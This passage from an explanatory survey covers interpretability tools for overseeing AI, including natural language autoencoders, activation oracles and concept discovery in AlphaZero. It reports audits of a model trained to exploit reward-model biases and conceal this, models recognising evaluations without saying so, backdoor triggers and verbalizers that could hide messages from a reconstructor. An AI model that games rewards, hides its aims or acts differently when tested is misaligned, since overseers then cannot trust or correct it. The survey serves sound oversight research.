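The warm start is the most obvious source of bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt for Claude's first summaries "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much these summaries matter, using another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters had Claude end every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information.

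False statements were harder to remove. When the experimenters told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false, the resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally. Yet only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's figure had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it was supposed to make things up. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary that dealt with the last word reached an FVE of 0.67, so a high score may depend mostly on identifying that word. These results come from a small model and a small training set. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often, although its FVE is lower, at 0.61.

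Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation represents or does. Similarly, someone who tells a taxi driver to stop at "the haunted house on the corner" will reach the right house even if it isn't haunted.

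Nothing in the reconstruction loss requires readable English either. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE went up. The researchers therefore penalise the verbalizer for moving away from its warm-started version. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $V_0$ is the version after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training maximises roughly

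$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \,\Vert\, V_0),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two versions choose their words.

This penalty can make it harder for an overseer to find an unfamiliar concept. If the target model used a concept that had no name, the verbalizer might convey it to the reconstructor most efficiently with an invented word or a strange combination of existing ones. The penalty discourages both because the warm-started version would hardly ever write them. The verbalizer could still describe the concept in a roundabout way, but only if the description fitted into a few hundred tokens and improved the reconstruction enough to justify its length.

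The reconstructor can also cause problems, because it is a copy of the target model and may interpret a description differently than a person would. The previous section described a model that treated "lack" as a synonym for "one sentence", and an NLA could also come to use words in ways a reader wouldn't recognize. To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the NLA did not rely much on exact wording or order.

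A plain statement can also help the reconstructor while misleading a person. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA falsely named a work that the passage did not mention, but the name pointed the reconstructor to roughly the right subject. Deleting true claims generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated ones.

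### Training without human answers

Nobody has to label activations during reinforcement learning, because the correct answer is the activation itself, which anyone with access to the model can record without understanding it. The overseer's mistakes therefore cannot enter training as wrong labels, which can happen when people train a reporter on their own answers.

In the vault example, an explainer that described only what a person would conclude from the video would give the same description of a real diamond and a perfect fake. If the predictor's activations differ between the two cases, that one description is not enough to reconstruct both exactly. The reconstruction loss therefore gives some advantage to an explainer that mentions the theft, whereas training on correct human answers about easy scenes does not.

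But the advantage is only as large as the difference between the activations, which may be tiny. The explainer could also convey the difference through any change of wording that the reconstructor had learned to recognise, as in the Alignment Research Center's counterexample about hidden messages. The warm start keeps the words close to their ordinary meaning, but it is itself a kind of simulation, in which Claude reads the same passage as the target model and guesses what a model would make of it. An NLA therefore begins by imitating a well-informed reader of the input. Reinforcement learning can move its descriptions towards what the activation contains, but may not do so where that differs from what such a reader would guess.

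### What auditors found

The clearest example of researchers learning something new from an NLA involves early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Nobody had thought to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that training had taught it to look for clues to a user's "real" language, and later found support for this in training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

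In a more controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. AI agents then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model errors.

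In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers had trained the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

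The result shows that free text can express a connection missing from a fixed dictionary, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time cannot rule out hidden problems in a model. The researchers also helped the agents by choosing a layer just before the middle of the network, because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not the reward model.

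The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests and other evaluations without saying so. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% on ordinary conversations. In a control group of 50 coding sessions, the NLA flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

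Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change it. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested changed the NLA's readings in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower them. Šekrst and Geld accept that the NLA detects some internal difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format might respond in the same way, without any belief about being tested. The percentages also don't estimate the model's confidence. In one test about blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test.

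### Whether the input already gives the answer

These findings would be less interesting if a good reader of the transcript could have made the same guesses. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raised this concern about two earlier methods: Patchscopes, which places an activation in a language model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about activations.

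Researchers first gave Llama 3 the same questions as the verbalizers LIT and Patchscopes, along with the original text but no activations. The questions were about familiar facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Averaged over six subjects, Llama 3 answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. The researchers then trained a separate model to recover the original text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most subjects. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activations (text inversion) and answering from its own general knowledge.

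To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained the target model on facts about fictional people. In one version, each person's details fitted stereotypes associated with their name, and LIT named the person's country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3%. Given activations from the model trained on the shuffled details, the verbalizer gave answers that matched the original, stereotypical details better than the shuffled ones, so its answers were mostly based on the names.

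In the last version, even the foods, sports and countries were invented. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of detail. The researchers then taught these inventions to the verbalizer but not to the target model, and LIT gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the subject.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the best direct reply in *Activation Oracles*. They trained a verbalizer on a wider range of tasks, rebuilt the shuffled version of the test, and had the target model read only "My name is" and the person's name. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with a trained one. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The trained verbalizers had never learned these details about the people, so at least some of their success must have come from the activations.

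Some of the low scores may also reflect information missing from the activations, since a model may not recall someone's favourite food when it reads their name. In a related test by Li and colleagues, linear probes, which have no world knowledge of their own, averaged only about 25%. But Karvonen and colleagues' reply concerns familiar answers such as "pizza", so it does not show that an explainer can report an invented food whose name it has never encountered.

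This criticism also affects how to interpret the hidden-objective audit. The NLA's training text did not include the invented Oxford paper, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had learned about the paper, so it may have drawn partly on its own memory. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find out what the model knows, because the copy and the original learned the same thing. But it would make the verbalizer's explanations weaker evidence that the original was thinking about the paper when it added chocolate to a recipe.

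### When the question supplies the answer

Karvonen and colleagues call their verbalizers activation oracles. An oracle answers a user's question, unlike an NLA, which writes whatever helps reconstruct the activations. The user enters placeholder symbols followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and the program adds the target model's activations at the placeholder positions.

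The training set had about a million examples: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. On the secret-keeping models from the earlier experiments, the oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read the model's internals. But the oracles are not calibrated, and they often give a definite answer when they are uncertain.

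A direct question is useful when an overseer knows what to look for, but it can also suggest the answer. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" 80% of the time when this is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A "yes" then only doubles the odds that it is true. Suppose an NLA mentions Russian in 20% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. It misses most of the true cases, but a mention multiplies the odds by 20. These invented figures show why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted statements. They also found that rewording a question changed scores by about 10% with oracles they trained themselves.

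*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports more discouraging tests on Qwen3 models. In one, the target model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. The testers gave the oracle activations for the same neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from both kinds of problem. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. In another test, about half of its answers were vague or generic.

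The testers also asked about political topics that the Qwen3 models censor. The oracle revealed censored information more readily without activations than with them. It had started as a copy of the same model, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship, so it could answer from its own knowledge. However, when the testers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the output could.

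Some of these problems may come from the training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in the standard question set and in the task of predicting nearby text, and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers and positions. It also warns that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle can do as well by reconstructing the surrounding text as by reading the model's state.

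### Same input, different model

The best way to rule out guessing from the prompt is to keep the input the same and change what the model knows, which the secret-keeping models make possible. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took NLAs trained on four ordinary models and applied them unchanged to versions with a secret word to hint at. The verbalizers' training did not include the secrets, but their descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions across twelve models. Some of these successes could still come from the text, since a reader might sometimes guess the word from hints in the conversation.

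Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, went further by subtracting the original model's activations from those of each secret-keeping model. When both models read the same text, most of the text's contribution cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of the extra training. Descriptions of these differences revealed the secret word for most of the models. This comes close to meeting the requirement that a report should change when the model's knowledge changes and the input does not.

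Bazzani and Mossing also tested for knowledge that a model has but does not state when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the first language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of a few activations from the text, and tried 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read the text and did far better than Qwen did with either. An overseer with Qwen's abilities would therefore have learned something new from the descriptions, but an overseer with Opus could have learned it from the text.

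NLAs have done worse at explaining why a model acted as it did. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations could predict the effect of editing a prompt. For example, one model misstated the range of a function, and agents had to predict whether renaming the function's parameters would change how often it did so. A claim that an edit mattered counted as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed by no more than 15. Agents with tools for reading activations, including NLAs, predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript.

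Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The NLA's score did not improve with training beyond the first 100 steps or with any of their changes to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better explainer reading the same activations would not help.

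### False claims and missing information

NLAs often make false claims about the input. For the line of verse "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the prompt. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details.

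Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such confabulations stayed about as frequent during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so they look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check important findings by other methods. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time because a good overall score does not make each claim trustworthy.

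One way to make the descriptions more accurate is to penalise false claims during training. When Bazzani and Mossing had Claude do this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Adding the penalty for only the last 50 steps worked better, and made checkable claims substantially more accurate. But Claude could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so it neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an overseer most needs to check.

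Checking an explanation against the text can also penalise an accurate one. "The user is a native Russian speaker" was probably false of the person who wrote the English prompt, but it seems to have accurately described how the model represented them. A judge who knew only the text might have called it a confabulation.

Other failures are omissions. Like Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bazzani and Mossing found that the choice of layer mattered. An NLA trained on layer 24 was better at finding six secret words when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They then trained a verbalizer on 28 layers at once, which made it better at finding these words and about as good or better on their other tests. Training still required reconstructing only layer 24, so it did little to reward mentioning information from other layers that did not help with that reconstruction.

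A verbalizer may be unable to express some information even if it reads the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. They do not know how far this limits NLAs and say it has not been a problem in their audits so far. But an audit that relied on descriptions would miss anything they left out, unless another method found it.

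## Extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers can look for concepts that nobody has noticed by studying a machine that plays a game better than people do. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Its concepts therefore did not come from people, and centuries of recorded games show much of what people know about chess.

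AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. The search uses those outputs to explore continuations before it selects a move.

### Human concepts in a self-taught player

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players already had. They defined a concept as a function $c$ that gives a number for any position $x$. One such function is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers wrote 116 functions themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They then fitted linear probes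 to about 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with a range of values, this meant minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g_w(h_n) - c(x_n)\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $h_n$ is AlphaZero's activation for position $x_n$ at one layer, $g_w$ is a linear probe with weights $w$, and the last term pushes most of the weights to zero. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training, which showed when and where each concept became readable.

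Many human concepts became readable, most of them starting after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the study's 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that from the tenth layer onwards, a probe predicted Stockfish's overall score with an $r^2$, or fraction of variance explained, above 0.75. The relative piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluations also settled close to those in chess manuals. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, examined games between versions from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He too thought AlphaZero had first learned what the pieces were worth and later improved its understanding of king safety.

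However, AlphaZero began training with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down, whereas people at first opened almost every game with the same pawn move and gradually added alternatives. Separate training runs also developed different preferences. When choosing between two well-known replies in the Ruy Lopez opening, two runs gave the first reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave the second reply 86% to 89%. Grandmasters consider the replies equally good. A pattern that researchers extract from one training run may therefore be specific to that run and not a discovery about chess.

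Like all linear probes, these probes could detect only concepts that someone had already defined, so they could not have found a new one, even if AlphaZero represented it clearly.

The probes' mistakes came closer to revealing something unlabelled. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, usually in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search follows exchanges to the end, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them. The errors therefore pointed to something the label had left out. The researchers recognised it because they already knew what capturing a queen meant. If the 12 positions had shared something unfamiliar, the researchers might have seen only noise.

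McGrath and colleagues also broke AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without using labels. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. The probes' accuracy usually stopped rising by about the tenth of 20 layers, so the team concluded that their list of human concepts covered only the earlier part of the network.

### Turning better and worse moves into a vector

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) replaced the human labels with AlphaZero's own ranking of moves. From any position, AlphaZero's search explores many lines of play and rates them. If it rates one line clearly above another, there is probably a reason. The better line may achieve something useful that the worse line doesn't, or avoid something harmful.

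Schut and colleagues assume that such a reason corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations at one layer. Let $h_t^{+}$ be the activation after $t$ moves of the better line and $h_t^{-}$ the activation after $t$ moves of the worse one. To find a concept that the better line increases, they solve

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot h_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot h_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,$$

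where $T$ is the length of the line. For something the better line avoids, they reverse the inequality. The norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$, and minimising it tends to make most of them zero. This is a convex problem, which means that a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a merely good one. As written, a vector made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the constraints, so a working version must require some positive gap between the two sides. The example below uses a gap of 1.

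Suppose an activation has only three numbers. After one move, the better line gives (4, 3, 1) and the worse line gives (2, 1, 2), so the difference is (2, 2, −1). The vectors (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) both produce a gap of 1, and both have a norm of 0.5, so they are tied. After two moves, the lines give (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), a difference of (2, −1, 0). The vector (0.5, 0, 0) again produces a gap of 1, but (0, 0.5, 0) produces −0.5, which breaks the constraint. The solution is therefore (0.5, 0, 0). If the first number rose with control of space and the second with the value of one's pieces, this vector would describe lines that gain space, even when they give up material.

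A real layer can have 16,384 numbers, so many vectors will fit a handful of comparisons. Schut and colleagues add constraints by also comparing the best line with worse lines that branch off from it one or more moves later. Some vectors will still fit a single position by accident, and others will correspond to concepts every player knows.

The method resembles contrast-consistent search, which also learns from pairs of activations instead of human labels. A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the chess method with Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should still work on systems that surpass people. But in chess each pair is already ordered, because AlphaZero's search has rated one line above the other.

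### Selecting for late, teachable and novel concepts

To avoid elementary concepts, the researchers concentrated on positions where AlphaZero and an earlier version of itself chose different moves. The earlier version was rated 75 Elo lower, a gap at which the stronger side is expected to score about 61% of the points. A concept that explains such a difference in moves probably emerged late in training.

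Schut and colleagues chose the layers to search by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with those from grandmasters' games. At layer 19, the activations from human games spanned 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. At the layer that produces the move probabilities, the counts were 6,544 and 6,771. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, so they took the extra directions as evidence that its games contain something human games do not.

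They then tested whether each candidate vector could be useful to a student. For each vector, they collected "prototypes", which are other positions where the better line satisfies the same constraints. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

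Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less than the students trained on prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes could bring a student to a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. However, students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so the prototypes may have been especially good lessons in chess generally, as well as examples of one concept.

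Teachable concepts then had to pass a test of novelty. Let $u_1^{\mathrm{h}}, \dots, u_k^{\mathrm{h}}$ be $k$ basis directions computed from the activations for human games, and $u_1^{\mathrm{a}}, \dots, u_k^{\mathrm{a}}$ the corresponding directions for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\mathrm{h}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\mathrm{a}}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

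Each term is the error in the best copy of $v$ that can be built from one set of directions. In the three-number example, suppose $k$ is 1, the human direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The best copy of (0.5, 0, 0) has an error of 0.16 with the human direction and 0.09 with AlphaZero's, so the novelty score is 0.07. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried.

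This score measures what people have played, which is not quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky over the board or takes too long to calculate. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* notes that AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions on the assumption that both sides play optimally. Human players have other aims, such as exploiting an opponent who is short of time.

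The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four chess players, all of whom had held world championship titles. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published results are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether Kramnik's earlier work on AlphaZero gave him an advantage.

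Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players chose a move in each position and explained their thinking. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated ones twice.

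| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last two changes as 16% and 6%, but its counts give 17 and 9 percentage points. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

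Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error calculated from the published counts across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than they report. They call the study a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

The players called some of the puzzles' ideas "clever" and "something new", and one a "very nice idea which is hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. They also found the puzzles "very complicated" and, in one case, "not natural".

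One published puzzle shows what they meant. On White's ninth move, a bishop needs a good square. The grandmaster put it on e3, which develops it naturally and helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

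That difference matters four moves later in AlphaZero's main line, when White leaves its queen under attack and captures a knight. Black takes the queen with a bishop, and White recaptures the bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up nine points for six. But the pawn's advance from h7 has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and White stands better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

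Players have long known about provoking a weakness and about sacrificing a queen. The grandmaster was surprised to see the two combined in a quiet position, where White makes no immediate threat after the sacrifice and keeps developing pieces. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

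### How much the players learned from AlphaZero

The third phase tests whether a person can apply a concept to new cases, which is what it means to know one. It also comes closer than any other experiment described so far to transferring a concept that the overseer lacked. But the players might have improved without learning any of the 13 concepts.

The grandmasters may simply have learned what kind of test they were taking. After the second phase, they knew that the right answer was often a strange-looking quiet move, and could look for one in the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible to it because they already look for unusual ideas. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test could have settled the question. Schut and colleagues used such a control for the student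 networks but not for the grandmasters.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection, that a player may know an idea and see it on the board but reject it because they miss a crucial move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, the provocation looks pointless unless the player has calculated that the queen sacrifice works. The grandmasters may therefore have failed because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. This plausibly explains their low initial scores, but it explains less of their later improvement, because their calculating ability can hardly have improved much during the study.

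Another problem is that an answer was scored as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Players got no credit for finding an equally good alternative, but full credit for guessing the right move for the wrong reason. Their written explanations could help distinguish these cases, but the researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy. If AlphaZero had been wrong about a position, the players would also have scored better by learning its mistake. That is less of a worry in chess than in other fields, since other engines can check a move.

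In the second phase, the players saw a series of moves that anyone with access to AlphaZero's search could have shown them. The activations only determined which positions belonged together. This selection made the lessons more effective in the experiments with student networks, but without a control group, we can't tell whether it also helped the grandmasters.

No one received a definition either. Schut and colleagues say their method does not produce a written description, and that any description in ordinary language would inevitably resemble existing concepts. They attempt to describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactical ideas to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but this would fit a large share of good chess. They also used a graph to link the vector to two familiar concepts, control of space and recapturing pieces, but they concede that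 it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common.

A new word could at least name the concept, as Hewitt and colleagues propose, with the prototypes as examples. A player may need only the skill, but an overseer who had learned a concept without a definition would find it hard to explain a decision to a colleague, or to notice that two people had learned different things from the same puzzles.

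### Concepts that never reached the grandmasters

Every concept shown to the grandmasters had already passed a test of whether a learner could pick it up from examples. The study therefore suggests that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are teachable, but it was not designed to find out how many are not. Suppose exactly 20 of them can be taught. A perfect teachability filter would select those 20 whether AlphaZero had 50 unfamiliar concepts or 50,000, and the grandmasters would get the same scores.

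This is the study's most important limitation for the question of whether a tool can report what its overseer does not know. A larger sample and a control group would make the results for the selected concepts more reliable, but they would provide no information about the concepts the filter removed. A chess player who wants new ideas can ignore those concepts, but an overseer needs to know about them to tell whether a model is relying on something people can't follow.

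Many of the discarded vectors may have fitted only one position or stood for concepts that weaker players already know, so the 97.6% is not an estimate of how much lies beyond human reach. Schut and colleagues report the figure together with their rule for choosing a student, so it may partly reflect that rule rather than failed lessons.

The student is also an imperfect substitute for a person. It is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, with the same architecture and part of the same training. It might easily learn a pattern spread over hundreds of activations that no person could hold in mind. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve might be such patterns, although four puzzles per concept are too few to tell. Conversely, one sentence of explanation might teach a person an idea that the student could not learn from a small set of positions.

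Other concepts never reached the filter, because the method assumes that a concept is a single sparse direction and that one concept explains a whole plan. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero may represent some concepts in other ways, and that a plan may depend on several concepts.

### Later work on game engines

Concepts that help explain standard chess might also fail outside it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but falls close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The paper notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard positions. If AlphaZero's concepts also depended on familiar arrangements of pieces, they would be closer to detailed experience of one kind of position than to general principles.

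According to the summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, had learned to look ahead. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that what such a network has learned to expect can override its look-ahead. Similarly, a concept that researchers find in an engine's activations may have little influence on some of its moves. The same paper mentions that an attempt to apply the logit lens to a superhuman Go engine produced only measures of how far the readings diverged.

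In October 2026, Press and Golubev tried to supply the missing definitions more directly. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), they had language models write each concept, or "motif", as a short program that returns true or false for any position. They too started by contrasting better and worse moves. Stockfish played on from its best move and from a weaker alternative, and a good motif had to be true of the positions that followed the best move and false of those that followed the alternative.

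A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may happen to separate the two groups without explaining anything, so Press and Golubev added positions in which White or Black had begun with the best move but thrown away the advantage later. They measured each motif's accuracy on unseen positions of each of the three kinds and used the lowest as its score. When they simply asked Anthropic's Fable 5 for motifs, those motifs scored 3.1% on average.

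Their method, BinProp, first lists motifs that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp then selects the listed motifs that best fit a particular move. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of eight models, but most of the difference between good and bad moves remained unexplained. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. The method also found useful motifs in Go, draughts and shogi.

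Some of the motifs have no name in chess but do have an exact definition. One, from Claude Opus 5, is true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. With enough time, a person could check this in any position, but no one can do the same with AlphaZero's vectors, because they lack a definition. However, AlphaZero's vectors do come from its internals. BinProp does not use the engine's internals, so its motifs may have nothing to do with them, and Press and Golubev do not claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning.

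People had been learning from superhuman engines long before either method existed. Chess masters who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often pushes the pawn in front of its rook up the board to restrict a castled king. In Go, AlphaGo's developers put the chance of a person playing its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol at one in 10,000. A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that human Go players improved after such programs appeared. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which cites the study, attributes the improvement to players breaking away from traditional strategies.

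These players learned from the engines' moves, not their activations, so people can learn new ideas from a machine's behaviour when they can watch it and try the ideas. Some players may only have memorised good moves without understanding why they work. The record of human play is also selective, like the grandmasters' puzzles, because players adopt the ideas they can use. An idea that no person could apply would not appear in human games, even if it decided many of the engine's games.

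## Discoveries made by examining networks in mathematics and biology

In the grandmaster study, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so AlphaZero was both the source of the ideas and the standard for judging the answers. In mathematics and biology, researchers can check an idea from a network more independently, by trying to prove it, looking it up in a database or running an experiment.

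### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, because it had learned a way to add that nobody had given it.

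The network turned out to place each number on a circle and add by rotating. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first layer converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The next layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
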